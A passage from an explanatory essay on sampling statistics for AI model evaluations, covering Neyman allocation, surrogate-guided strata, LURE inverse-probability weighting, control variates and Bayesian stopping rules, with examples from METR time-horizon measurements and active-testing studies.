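| Cost-adjusted Neyman | 250 | 30 | 0.032 |
| Equal money | 500 | 20 | 0.035 |
| Neyman, ignoring cost | 62 | 37 | 0.040 |
| Equal numbers | 38 | 38 | 0.047 |

Variance is inversely proportional to the budget, so an evaluator who ran equal numbers of tests would need about $2,200 to match the best plan. Dividing the money equally does quite well and doesn't require knowing the standard deviations.

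Rough guesses are usually enough. If the evaluator knows nothing about the agent tasks and assumes a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest possible for pass/fail scores, the formula gives 167 and 33 tests, and the standard error is still 0.032. If the evaluator guesses 0.1 when the true value is 0.3, the formula gives 500 and 20 tests, the same as the equal-money plan. If all strata have the same costs and standard deviations, the formula reduces to sampling in proportion to weight, which is a sensible default when the evaluator has no information.

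The evaluator can get such guesses from the failure rates of an earlier model, or from a cheaper model's answers to the same questions.

### Planning with a surrogate model

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, use a surrogate model to plan the whole evaluation. Their estimand is the tested model's average score on a fixed pool of questions, and they want to estimate it by grading only a small sample. They proceed as follows:

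1. The surrogate answers every question in the pool ten times.
2. For each question, they group answers with the same meaning and calculate the *semantic entropy*, a measure of how much the answers differ in meaning. It equals −Σ p × log p, where p is each group's share of the answers. If all ten agree, it is 0, and if they split five to five, it is 0.69.
3. They put all questions with zero entropy in one stratum and divide the rest by entropy into four strata of equal size.
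4. For each stratum h, they take the share of answers in the largest group and average it over the stratum's N_h questions. They call this average p_h, and make the number of tests proportional to N_h × (√(p_h × (1 − p_h)) + 0.75).
5. They draw that many questions at random from each stratum, run the tested model on them and grade its answers. They then weight each stratum's average by its share of the pool.

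The fourth step is Neyman allocation with a stand-in for the unknown standard deviation. A pass/fail score with success rate p has a standard deviation of √(p × (1 − p)), and Liu and colleagues replace p with the surrogate's agreement with itself. A surrogate can agree with itself and still be wrong, for example by giving the same wrong answer ten times. The tested model may also struggle with different questions than the surrogate does.

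The offset of 0.75 limits the damage when the surrogate predicts poorly. The square root is between 0 and 0.5, so the relative sampling rate per question ranges only from 0.75 to 1.25. Suppose a pool has 3,000 questions, of which 1,800 have zero entropy, and the other four strata have 300 each, with p_h of 0.9, 0.8, 0.65 and 0.5. Of 100 tests, the zero-entropy stratum gets 49, fairly close to the 60 it would get under proportional allocation. Without the offset, it would get the minimum of one test, and a single wrong answer there would shift the whole estimate by 60 percentage points.

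Liu and colleagues prove that their estimate is unbiased for any division into strata and any allocation that gives each stratum at least one test. The proof fixes both at the start, so every question in a stratum has the same chance of selection. The sample average is therefore unbiased for that stratum, and the weighted total is unbiased for the pool. The proof does not cover an allocation that responds to the tested model's scores, because the number of tests in a stratum would then be correlated with its sample average. The surrogate's answers are fixed before scoring begins, so a bad surrogate makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

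They tested the method on three text benchmarks and one with images, using small and large models from the Qwen and GPT-5.4 families as surrogates and tested models. They already had all the answers, so they could simulate 3,000 samples for each setting and compare the estimates with the true score. With 70 graded answers, the mean squared error was up to 28% lower than with simple random sampling, which makes the typical error about 15% smaller. To reach the same accuracy, the method needed 15% to 28% fewer graded answers, or 22.9% fewer on average. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, GPT-5.4 needed 22 graded answers instead of 30. (Liu and colleagues chose strata after finding that importance weighting did no better than simple random sampling.)

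Much of the gain came from the mild tilt toward uncertain questions. In a separate comparison on MMLU-Redux, a set of 3,000 academic questions, proportional allocation over the same strata had 91.4% of the mean squared error of simple random sampling, averaged over five budgets. The surrogate's plan reduced this to 83.7%, and a plan based on the tested model's true standard deviations reduced it to 82.8%. The difference between these two plans is too small to resolve with 3,000 simulated samples. At a budget of 100 tests, the surrogate's plan appeared to do better than the theoretical optimum, which must be due to chance or rounding.

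The savings are measured only in graded answers. On MMLU-Pro, the surrogate had to produce more than 120,000 answers to save the evaluator 74 gradings. That can be worthwhile if experts do the grading, or if the same surrogate answers can help plan the evaluation of several models. All four benchmarks also have answers that a program can extract and compare, and Liu and colleagues say extending the method to open-ended answers remains difficult.

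### More tasks or more repeats

The plan must also set the number of attempts at each item. The best number depends on how much success rates differ between items (B) and how much outcomes differ between attempts at the same item (W). If a new item costs *a* and an attempt costs *b*, the number of attempts that gives the lowest variance for the money is

k = √( (W / B) × (a / b) )

METR makes six attempts at each task. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, B is 0.167 and W is 0.083, and six attempts per task is the best choice when a new task costs 72 times as much as an attempt. The ratio may well be high, because METR usually pays skilled professionals to attempt each task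 to measure how long it takes. The ratio is low for a benchmark that already has thousands of unused items, so it is generally better to use new items before repeating old ones.

A single attempt at each task can give a good estimate, but the evaluator may be unable to tell how good it is. Suppose an evaluation has 880 tasks and the estimand is the average score over five planned attempts at each. If the model always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, one attempt per task gives the exact score. If it solves every task about half the time, the estimate will typically be off by about 1.7 percentage points. One attempt per task produces similar data in both cases, so the interval has to be wide enough to cover the error in the inconsistent case.

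Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, solve this by repeating a random subset of tasks. With a budget of 1,100 outputs, they run each of the 880 tasks once and 220 of them a second time, choosing all the attempts before they see any result. They count how often the two attempts disagree. If disagreements are few, the attempts they didn't run would probably have changed the estimate little, which justifies a narrower interval.

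They used recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems, to compare this plan with drawing 1,100 of the 4,400 planned attempts at random. Random draws would miss about 24% of the tasks. The planned repeats gave narrower 95% intervals for 15 of 16 model configurations. The median reduction was 30.6% in interval width and 87% in mean squared error. With 15 repeated tasks, the intervals were narrower for only 9 of the 16 configurations.

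Cheng and colleagues also prove that choosing each new attempt based on earlier results cannot make the worst-case interval shrink at a faster rate than this fixed plan does as the numbers of tasks and repeats grow. The proof covers tests where all attempts at a task agree, and it requires intervals that would be valid for any possible set of outcomes. This supports fixing the plan in advance, although adaptation could still narrow the interval by a constant factor, which may be useful in practice.

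The method performed badly on agents. When an attempt could include up to two agent episodes, its intervals were narrower than those from random draws in only 6 of 144 comparisons. It works best with many tasks and few disagreements. In constructed data with no disagreements, repeating about 10% of tasks gave intervals 31% wider than those from random draws when there were 128 tasks, but 34% narrower when there were 512. Agent benchmarks often have too few tasks to benefit.

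### Pilots that do not count toward the score

An evaluator with no earlier model or surrogate can run a small pilot on the tested model, use it to set the allocation, and leave its results out of the estimate. The pilot's share of the final sample is then always zero, so the covariance formula gives zero bias. The main run needs a fresh draw of items. Deliberately rerunning the pilot's items would carry the pilot's sampling error into the estimate, because many items give the same result every time.

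The variance is inversely proportional to the budget, so discarding a share f of the budget multiplies the variance by 1 / (1 − f). In the two-stratum example, a $200 pilot leaves $800 for the main run. Even if the pilot reveals both standard deviations exactly, the standard error rises from 0.032 to 0.035, no better than dividing the full $1,000 equally without a pilot. A $100 pilot would limit the standard error to 0.033, but it might pay for only 25 of the cheap tests and 3 of the expensive ones. If the expensive tests have a 10% failure rate, there is a 73% chance that all three pass, which gives an observed standard deviation of zero for the stratum that should get three quarters of the money.

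A discarded pilot is therefore a poor way to fine-tune an allocation when tests are expensive, and a rough guess will often work just as well. A pilot is more useful for getting the test to work. METR first tries a new model on a small "dev set" of tasks, where it chooses the agent software and fixes faults that make the model fail for irrelevant reasons. It then measures performance on a separate, larger set. Because METR has adjusted the software to the dev set, scores on those tasks would tend to be too high, and it would need to keep them separate from the final results even if it never changed the allocation.

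Evaluators should report what a pilot found alongside the failure rate from the main run, even though that rate excludes the pilot. If a pilot test yields working instructions for a weapon, for example, the developer has a fault to fix.

### When the plan is out of date

A plan based on last year's models can be badly wrong for this year's. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes with 50% success, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR fits a curve to results on tasks of different lengths, so it needs tasks both above and below the horizon. In March 2026, it tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and put its horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR called measurements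 in this range "unstable and less meaningful" than those with better task coverage. On May 8, METR added a notice to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Choices made after the run also matter more when the test has become too easy for the model. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a mistake in the curve fitting lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones. Fixing the number of tests in advance does not stop later analysis choices from changing the estimate. The plan would also have to specify the analysis, which might have committed METR to the mistake.

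Moving effort during the run would hardly have helped, because METR had only five tasks to move it to. If a model always solves half of the tasks in this range and never solves the rest, a sample of five gives a success rate with a standard error of 22 percentage points, however many attempts the evaluator makes. METR lacked long tasks, and new ones take time to write and check. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR*, a LessWrong forum post, called for tasks of between 16 hours and five days and described the problem as easy to fix.

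Defenders of a fixed plan can reply that evaluators should revise it between runs. METR did this in January 2026, when *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The change noticeably tightened the intervals for recent models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes another revision, which METR published on November 20. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the revision added tasks far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones.

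Revising the allocation between runs keeps the statistical advantages of a fixed plan. The previous run serves as a pilot that requires no extra work, since METR had already used its results to measure earlier models. METR can use everything it learned from those results to settle the new allocation before the new model's first score.

The weakness of this reply is the delay. More than six months passed between METR's notice and the November update, and a developer deciding whether to release a model may have only weeks. Evaluators can shorten the wait by keeping a reserve of harder tasks and stating in advance when they will use it, for example if a model solves more than 80% of the longest tasks in the main set. They would then report the reserve as a separate run with its own fixed number of tests and leave the first score unchanged. But they have to prepare the reserve before they know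 whether they will need it, and tasks that take an expert several days are expensive to prepare.

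## Adapt at random and weight by the recorded probabilities

An evaluator following a fixed plan cannot use what they learn during the run. If the first 50 tests suggest that a model handles phishing requests safely but fails on malware, the evaluator must still allocate the remaining tests to suit last year's model. Researchers who work on *active testing*, in which evaluators pick the most informative items to test or grade, argue that evaluators can avoid this waste. They can choose each item at random, change the probabilities after every result, and still get an unbiased estimate.

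The evaluator gives every untested item some chance of being drawn, records the probabilities before each draw, and weights each result by the inverse of its probability. This is *inverse-probability weighting*, which pollsters have long used. If a survey interviews one villager in ten and one city resident in a thousand, each city resident's answer has to count a hundred times as much as a villager's.

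The probability of selecting each item can depend on earlier scores, on a surrogate model that the evaluator retrains after every test, or on a hunch about long prompts. Poorly chosen probabilities make the estimate less precise, but they don't bias it. An auditor can recompute the estimate from the recorded probabilities and the scores, without knowing why the evaluator preferred some items. The auditor does need proof that the evaluator recorded the probabilities before drawing and didn't repeat the draw until a convenient item came up.

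### Why the weights remove the bias

Take a pool of N items, and let L_i be the score of item i, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The estimand is the average score over the pool. The evaluator draws one item, with probability q_i for item i, and reports L_i / (N × q_i). Averaged over all possible draws, the report is

Σ q_i × L_i / (N × q_i) = (1/N) × Σ L_i

The probabilities cancel, which leaves the pool average. This works for any odds, provided that none of them is zero.

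Now suppose the evaluator has tested some items and uses their scores to set new odds for the rest. The tested items' contribution to the pool average is exactly the sum of their scores divided by N. To estimate the untested items' contribution, the evaluator draws one of them and divides its score by N × q. This estimate is unbiased by the same cancellation. Adding the two parts gives an unbiased estimate of the whole pool average, whatever the earlier scores were and however they changed the odds.

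Each draw therefore produces an unbiased estimate, and the evaluator averages these estimates using weights fixed in advance. In the ten-prompt example, each stage's estimate was also unbiased on its own, but the first results determined how much weight each stage got. Fixed weights can't depend on the results, so the covariance that caused the bias is zero.

The evaluator must also fix the total number of tests in advance. Stopping as soon as the estimate looks low reintroduces the bias, even if the probabilities are recorded perfectly.

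### The LURE estimator

The standard formula comes from Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*. They call it LURE, for "levelled unbiased risk estimator", where risk means the average loss or failure rate. If the evaluator tests M items from a pool of N, and the m-th item has score L_m and had probability q_m when the evaluator drew it, the estimate is

(1/M) × Σ v_m × L_m

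with the weight

v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × ( 1/((N − m + 1) × q_m) − 1 )

At the m-th draw, N − m + 1 items are left, so a uniform draw would pick each with probability 1/(N − m + 1). The fraction 1/((N − m + 1) × q_m) divides this probability by q_m, the probability the drawn item actually had. It is 1 if the draw was uniform, below 1 if the evaluator favoured the item, and above 1 if the evaluator made the item less likely to be drawn. Subtracting 1 gives the size of the correction.

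The factor (N − M)/(N − m) reduces the correction for early draws, because their scores also enter the later estimates as known results. It rises to 1 at the last draw. If the evaluator tests nearly the whole pool, the factor is close to zero for most draws and their weights approach 1, since little remains to estimate.

Suppose an evaluator can test two of four prompts, A, B, C and D. The model fails only on A, so the true failure rate is 25%. The evaluator suspects that the model will fail on A, and gives A a 0.4 chance in the first draw and the others 0.2 each. If A is drawn first and the model fails, the evaluator gives B, a similar prompt, a 0.5 chance in the second draw. If A is not drawn first, A gets a 0.5 chance in the second draw. In both cases, the other two remaining prompts get 0.25 each.

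An item drawn first with probability 0.4 has the weight 1 + (2/3) × (1/(4 × 0.4) − 1) = 0.75. An item drawn second with probability 0.5 has the weight 1 + 1 × (1/(3 × 0.5) − 1) = 0.67. The possible results are as follows:

| When the evaluator tests A | Chance | Plain average | LURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 50% | 37.5% |
| Second | 30% | 50% | 33.3% |
| Not at all | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Average over all runs | | 35% | 25% |

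The plain average is ten percentage points too high because the evaluator looks for failures and usually finds the only one. LURE's weights remove this bias, so its estimate averages exactly 25%, the true failure rate. Its typical error is 16 percentage points, compared with 25 for two prompts chosen with equal probability, so giving likely failures a higher chance of selection also makes the estimate more precise in this case.

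The simplest version of the method gives every draw's estimate the same weight, so early items count too much because their scores reappear in all later estimates. Even when two of four prompts are drawn with equal probabilities, the first score gets a weight of 1.25 and the second 0.75. LURE is called "levelled" because it combines the draws so that both scores get a weight of 1.

The weights average 1 over many runs but rarely in a single run, so a run's estimated failure and pass rates rarely add up to 100%. If the evaluator draws A and then B, for example, the estimates are 37.5% and 33.3%. Dividing both by the run's average weight makes them add up to 100%, but they are then no longer exactly unbiased.

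Farquhar and colleagues also show that the ideal probability of selecting an item is proportional to its loss. A single test would then give the exact pool average, because dividing an item's loss by its probability gives the same number for every item. An evaluator who knew these probabilities wouldn't need to run the evaluation, but they show that a surrogate model should try to predict the tested model's loss on each item.

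### From training data to test data

Farquhar and colleagues developed LURE for active learning, in which a developer chooses the most informative examples to label and train on. They first tested it on fixed models, which is the same problem as evaluation. The plain average overstated the loss because the selection rule picks hard examples more often, and LURE removed this bias. When they used LURE's weights to train neural networks, however, the models were often slightly worse. A network tends to have a lower loss on its training data than on new data, and the bias towards hard examples partly offsets this. Evaluation involves no training, so it has no such error to offset.

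*Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) turned the estimator into an evaluation method. A surrogate model predicts how likely each possible answer to an item is to be correct. The evaluator uses these probabilities and the tested model's answer to calculate the expected loss on each item, then draws items with probability proportional to that loss. The method needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling to estimate the loss equally accurately on the image datasets Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and about half as many on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10.

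The choice of surrogate mattered a great deal. In an experiment by Kossen and colleagues with only 250 training images, using the tested network as its own surrogate gave worse results than random sampling. The network was confident in many of its mistakes, so the lottery seldom picked them. A random forest, which needs much less compute, was the best surrogate in that experiment. Kossen and colleagues attribute this to the forest and the network making different mistakes.

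### Cheap surrogates for language models

Retraining a surrogate after every label is impractical if the surrogate is a large language model. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, show that this retraining is unnecessary. They put a small number of labelled examples, usually 50, in the surrogate's prompt and leave the surrogate unchanged for the whole run.

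The experiments covered Llama-2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters, with and without examples in the prompt, on four classification tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive. The pools contained 2,200 to 10,000 texts, and the evaluator could obtain up to 400 labels. Llama-2 surrogates reduced the squared error by a median of 32% compared with random sampling, across datasets, tested models, surrogates and budgets. The 7-billion-parameter surrogate often worked for testing the 70-billion-parameter model too.

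These experiments estimated log loss, which depends on the probability the model gives to the correct label, rather than the share of wrong answers. Drawing items by expected log loss normally requires the tested model's predictions for the entire pool, so it saves labels but no model calls. Berrada and colleagues therefore also tried basing the drawing probabilities only on the surrogate's uncertainty, so that the tested model runs only on the items drawn. This still worked well when the small Llama-2 model guided the evaluation of the large one. This version is the useful one for evaluators whose main expense is running an agent for hours.

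The experiments support weighted sampling guided by a surrogate, but they do not show how much an evaluator gains by changing the odds partway through a run. The surrogate never changed, so the tested model's scores did not affect the odds, and the evaluator could have written down the relative odds of all the items before the run. This makes the method close to the fixed surrogate plan that Liu and colleagues use for their strata.

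### Zero chances and very small ones

Many obvious rules for choosing test items involve no randomness. An evaluator might always test the prompt that the surrogate scores as most dangerous, or drop a category after ten tests without a failure. Some items then have no chance of selection, and weighting cannot make up for their missing results. Farquhar and colleagues show that the estimate is too low by exactly the ignored items' contribution to the pool average. If an evaluator never tests 4,000 of 10,000 prompts and the model fails on 1% of those, the estimated failure rate will be 0.4 percentage points too low on average.

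The same problem is worse in human red teaming. The method applies only to items that exist before the draw. When a red teamer invents a new attack after seeing an earlier one succeed, that attack wasn't drawn from a list, so it has no probability to record.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest two ways to make selection from a fixed ranking random. The evaluator can convert the ranking scores into probabilities, or pick uniformly at random some of the time and follow the ranking otherwise. The second option is formally unbiased but can waste most of the tests. Suppose the evaluator has 10,000 prompts and 100 tests, and picks at random 10% of the time. The prompts at the top of the ranking were almost certain to be picked, so each has a weight of about 0.01 or less, while the ten or so random prompts have weights of nearly 10. The estimate is no more precise than one from ten random tests.

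Small selection probabilities cause trouble because they produce large weights. With 100 tests drawn from a large pool, a failure on an item that was one tenth as likely to be selected as under uniform sampling counts as ten failures and adds ten percentage points to the estimated failure rate.

For pass/fail scores and a large pool, a short formula shows when a lottery beats random sampling. Let p be the true failure rate, and let w be the average weight that the pool's failing items would have if the evaluator drew them. The variance of the estimate is about

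p × (w − p) / M

Random sampling gives every item a weight of 1, so a lottery is more precise only if w is below 1. This requires the failures to be mostly on items that the evaluator favoured. The weights of passing items don't matter, because those items score zero.

Suppose the model fails on 5% of prompts, and a surrogate flags a fifth of the pool as risky. The table compares several ways of splitting the tests between flagged and unflagged prompts. One column is for a good surrogate, whose flagged prompts include 80% of the failures, and the other is for a useless one, whose flagged prompts include only 20%.

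| Share of tests on flagged prompts | Weight of a flagged / unflagged failure | Variance with a good surrogate | Variance with a useless surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (random sampling) | 1 / 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 0.4 / 1.6 | 62% | 138% |
| 90% | 0.22 / 8 | 182% | 673% |

Putting half of the tests on the flagged prompts cuts the variance by 38% if the surrogate is good and raises it by 38% if it is useless. Putting 90% there makes the estimate worse than random sampling even with the good surrogate, because the few failures the surrogate missed each get a weight of 8.

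Incorrect labels can have a similar effect. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, Berrada and colleagues used the large Llama-2 model, prompted with examples, as both the surrogate and the tested model. After 400 labels, the estimate's squared error was more than three times that of random sampling. They found that 75% of the 45 texts on which the tested model had the highest loss were mislabeled. The surrogate and the tested model agreed on the right answer, so these texts were unlikely to be drawn, and when one was, its wrong label produced a large loss with a large weight. Removing the high-loss texts from the pool solved the problem. An unreliable answer key or judge could cause the same problem in other evaluations, on questions that look easy.

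### Why the method struggled on generative tasks

Liu and colleagues tried to extend the method to generative tasks, in which a model writes out its reasoning and answer freely and a program extracts the answer. They tested two versions of LURE on their four benchmarks, with 100 graded answers each. The first based its sampling probabilities on the surrogate's uncertainty about each next token, averaged over the response. The second used semantic entropy, the measure of differences in meaning that they also used to form their strata. Neither version beat random sampling on any of the four benchmarks.

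Part of the explanation is that uncertainty is harder to measure in free text. In the classification tasks, a surrogate spreads its probability over a few labels, and the expected log loss can be computed directly from those probabilities. In free text, a surrogate can spread its probability over many wordings while still giving most of it to one answer. Liu and colleagues also point out that modern models tend to be overconfident, so their uncertainty scores cluster near zero and barely separate easy questions from hard ones. Semantic entropy handles the variation in wording, but it doesn't correct for a surrogate that gives high probability to a wrong answer.

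They conclude that weighting individual items causes the failure, because the weights magnify every disagreement between the surrogate and the tested model. The comparison doesn't quite establish this. Their own stratified method also weights results by the inverse of their selection probabilities, but its offset keeps the sampling rates of different questions fairly close together, so no weight can become very large. Testing LURE with selection probabilities that are equally close together would show whether the failure comes from the weights or only from extreme probabilities.

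The classification results were also less uniform than one would expect from the 32%. Berrada and colleagues measured the correlation between the surrogate's signal and the tested model's actual loss. On a task of classifying sentences as subjective or objective, the correlation was 0.80 when the large Llama-2 model guided the evaluation of the small one, and the squared error after 100 labels was 72% lower than with random sampling. When the small model guided the evaluation of the large one, the correlation was about zero and the error was 25% higher than with random sampling.

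A similar pattern appeared on MMLU, a harder set of multiple-choice questions. When both models had examples in the prompt and the large model was the surrogate, the error for the small model was 54% lower after 400 labels. When the large model was under test without examples, two of the three surrogates beat random sampling, by 6% and 21%. With examples, which made the large model more accurate, all three did worse than random sampling, by 3% to 40%. This is discouraging for frontier evaluations, where the model under test is often the strongest available, so any surrogate is weaker. Even the large Llama-2 models in these tests date from 2023.

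Berrada and colleagues report the *median* squared error over repeated runs, whereas Liu and colleagues report the *mean*. The median can hide rare, large errors caused by large weights. Suppose a model fails on 1% of prompts, and the surrogate gives each failing prompt a tenth of the probability it would have under uniform random sampling. With 100 tests, about 90% of runs find no failures and report 0%, which could falsely reassure a developer who runs the evaluation only once. The other runs report about 10% or more. The estimate is unbiased, and its median squared error is the same as under uniform sampling, but its mean squared error is ten times as high.

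LURE helps when the surrogate can predict the tested model's losses and the sampling probabilities are no more uneven than the accuracy of those predictions justifies. Losses are harder to predict for free text, but LURE can fail in the same way on a classification task if the surrogate is weak.

### Limiting the weights

The simplest remedy is to set a minimum selection probability. Kossen and colleagues raised any probability below 0.2 times the uniform probability to that level, which limits the weights to about 5. Berrada and colleagues used 0.1, for a limit of about 10. The estimate stays unbiased as long as the evaluator records the raised probabilities and uses them in the weights. However, some tests go to items that the surrogate predicts will be uninformative, and if those predictions are right, the tests are partly wasted.

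Mixing the lottery with random sampling has a similar effect. In the example with the good surrogate, an evaluator who wanted 90% of the tests on flagged prompts could use that lottery half the time and pick at random from the whole pool otherwise. Flagged prompts would then get 55% of the tests. The variance would drop from 182% to 63% of the random-sampling figure, and with the useless surrogate it would drop from 673% to 152%.

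Avoiding extreme sampling probabilities also limits the loss of precision when early results mislead. Suppose two hazard categories of equal size both have a 5% failure rate, but one happens to show more failures at first. If the evaluator gives that category an 80% chance on each later draw, the variance from those draws is 59% higher than with an even split. With a 60% chance, it is only about 4% higher. The weighting keeps the estimate unbiased in both cases.

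A *control variate* reduces the variance in another way, by subtracting the part of each score that a cheap model can predict. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, combine this idea with LURE. Before the run, a cheap model supplies a predicted score for every item in the pool. The evaluator then replaces each actual score L with

L − λ × (predicted score − average predicted score)

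and applies the LURE weights to these adjusted scores. The differences from the average prediction sum to zero over the pool, so the adjustment leaves the pool average unchanged and the estimate unbiased for any fixed λ. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary LURE.

In the pool of four prompts, suppose the cheap model predicts a 70% chance of failure for A and 10% for each of the others, so its average prediction is 25%. With λ = 1, A's score changes from 1 to 0.55, and the other scores change from 0 to 0.15. The possible estimates now range from 19% to 31%, instead of from 0% to 37.5%, and the typical error drops from 16 percentage points to about 4.

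Poor predictions add noise instead of removing it. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues suggest λ = 1 for a cheap model whose predictions are strongly related to the true scores, and λ = 0.5 as a cautious choice. The evaluator can also estimate λ from the results as they come in, but this introduces a bias that disappears only as the number of tests grows.

They tested the method on four tabular datasets and two image datasets, with 500 labels and 1,000 repetitions for each. Its median squared error was lower than LURE's and random sampling's in nearly every comparison. On both image datasets, random sampling beat ordinary LURE, which they attribute to a surrogate that predicted the losses badly. They did not test language models, so it is unclear whether the correction would make LURE work on the generative tasks where it failed. Their predictions also require the tested model's answer to every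 item, although an evaluator could instead use any forecast of the score made before the run.

They also derive confidence intervals for their method and for LURE. Berrada and colleagues had estimated the error by resampling the weighted scores, which ignores that each draw depends on earlier ones. The new intervals account for this dependence, and in the experiments they reached their intended 90% coverage. But coverage is guaranteed only for large samples and when every item has a minimum probability of being drawn. Like the textbook interval, the ordinary LURE interval shrinks to zero width when a run finds no failures, which happens in 90% of runs in the example above.

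Tijana Zrnic and Emmanuel Candès developed a related method, active statistical inference. According to Ashouritaklimi and colleagues, its sequential version takes items one at a time as they arrive and labels each with a known probability. This suits an evaluator who monitors live traffic and has no fixed pool to draw from. In Ashouritaklimi and colleagues' own comparison, prediction-powered active testing did better than active statistical inference when the sampling probabilities could change during the run, and about equally well when they were fixed.

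The same reasoning applies when a cheap language-model judge grades every response and more expensive human experts grade a random sample to correct it. The estimate is the judge's average plus the weighted average of the differences between the experts' grades and the judge's. Each response's chance of expert review should be proportional to √(d/c), by the calculation behind Neyman allocation, where d is the expected squared difference between the two grades and c is the cost of the review. If the judge is wrong on 2% of clear cases and 32% of borderline ones, experts should review borderline cases four times as often. If borderline cases also cost four times as much to review, experts should review them only twice as often.

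None of these remedies can undo a poor early choice of probabilities. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2022) lists this among LURE's weaknesses. Each result's weight depends on the probabilities at the time of the draw, so an item that the evaluator wrongly considered safe at the start keeps its large weight even after the surrogate has improved. The paper proposes dropping the weights and using the improved surrogate to predict the score of every item in the pool, which also lets the evaluator choose items without random sampling. The accuracy of the estimate then depends on how well the surrogate predicts those scores.

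## Adapt freely and let a statistical model carry the estimate

Bayesian statisticians defend a broader version of Kossen and colleagues' proposal to drop the weights and rely on a model. The evaluator starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over possible failure rates that expresses their beliefs before testing. They then use the results to update it to a *posterior*, which expresses what they should believe afterwards. If the prior and the model of the data are right, the evaluator doesn't need to record selection probabilities and can watch every result, move tests between categories and stop at any time.

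### Two failures in twenty prompts

Suppose two evaluators each run 20 prompts and see two failures, the second on the last prompt. One had planned to run 20 prompts, and the other had planned to stop at the second failure.

Let p be the true failure rate. Two failures can fall among 20 prompts in 190 ways, so under the fixed plan the probability of two failures is 190 × p² × (1 − p)¹⁸. Under the other plan the last prompt must be a failure, which leaves 19 places for the earlier one, so the probability is 19 × p² × (1 − p)¹⁸.

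These probabilities, viewed as functions of p, are *likelihoods*. The posterior is the prior multiplied by the likelihood and rescaled to add up to 1. One likelihood is ten times the other at every value of p, but the rescaling removes this factor. Given the data and the prior, the posterior does not depend on why testing stopped, which is known as the *stopping rule principle*. With a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, both evaluators get a posterior mean of 13.6% and a 95% interval from about 3% to 30%.

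Conventional statistics treats the two runs differently:

| | Fixed plan of 20 | Stop at the second failure |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean, uniform prior | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| Average of the pooled mean if the true rate is 10% | 10% | 16.5% |
| Chance of a result this good if the true rate is 25% | 9.1% | 3.1% |

Under one plan but not the other, an evaluator using the usual 5% significance level could therefore conclude that the failure rate is below 25%, even though the test logs are identical. Bayesians find this absurd, because the evaluator's intentions had no effect on what the model did.

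A commenter on the forum LessWrong explains the intuition with 20 coin flips in *You are a little off :P*. Someone who knows only the totals can learn from the stopping rule, because it rules out some orders of heads and tails, but the rule adds nothing for someone who has the full sequence.

Not all statisticians accept this. Lindsey (1997) argues in *Stopping rules and the likelihood function* that a likelihood must contain at least the information needed to carry out the experiment. Stopping at the second failure requires knowing the results in order, while a plan with a fixed number of trials requires only the total. On this view, two designs can have different underlying likelihoods even when their reported likelihoods are the same.

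### When the evaluator can ignore the allocation rule

The same argument covers decisions about where to test next. Each step contributes two factors to the probability of the whole test log: the probability that the evaluator makes that decision given the results so far, and the probability of the outcome. Only the second factor depends on the failure rates, so the first is a constant that cancels when the posterior is normalized.

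This requires the analysis to include everything that influenced the decisions. If an evaluator avoids malware prompts because of failures in a pilot and then deletes the pilot data, the choice still carries information about the failure rate, and the remaining log is misleading.

A Bayesian model also needs strata and weights. In the example with 700 security tests and 300 office tests, a model with a single failure rate would put the overall rate at about 14%, no better than the pooled mean. A model with a separate rate for each stratum, uniform priors and the real traffic weights would typically put it at about 3.2%, close to the true 2.9%.

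Failure rates must also stay the same during the run, unless the statistical model allows for change. If a provider updates the system halfway through and the evaluator has moved most later tests to security requests, the results mix the effect of the update with the difference between categories.

### Stopping when the interval is narrow

Pilditch bases optstop, his software for ending tests early, on the stopping rule principle. The software works at both the item level and the group level, where a group is usually one model's results on one task.

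1. The evaluator defines the groups, puts the items in random order and sets a precision target for each level.
2. After each attempt, optstop updates its estimate for that item. Once the estimate is precise enough, it skips the item's remaining attempts.
3. At regular intervals, optstop fits a model to all the results in the group and calculates a 97% *credible interval* for the average success rate. According to the posterior, the true value has a 97% chance of lying in this range. If the interval is narrower than the target, optstop ends the group and skips any items it has not run.

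A target width of 0.05 means that the group's average is known to within about 2.5 percentage points either way. For pass/fail scores, the group model gives each item its own success rate θ_i, with

log( θ_i / (1 − θ_i) ) = μ + σ × z_i

where μ is the group's typical level, σ measures how much items differ, and z_i is a standard normal variable for item i. The software estimates μ and σ from all the items together. If an item has one attempt and one success, its observed success rate is 100%, but the model pulls its estimate towards those of the other items. The pull is weaker for items with more attempts. Statisticians call this *partial pooling*, and it helps when some items have ten attempts and others only one.

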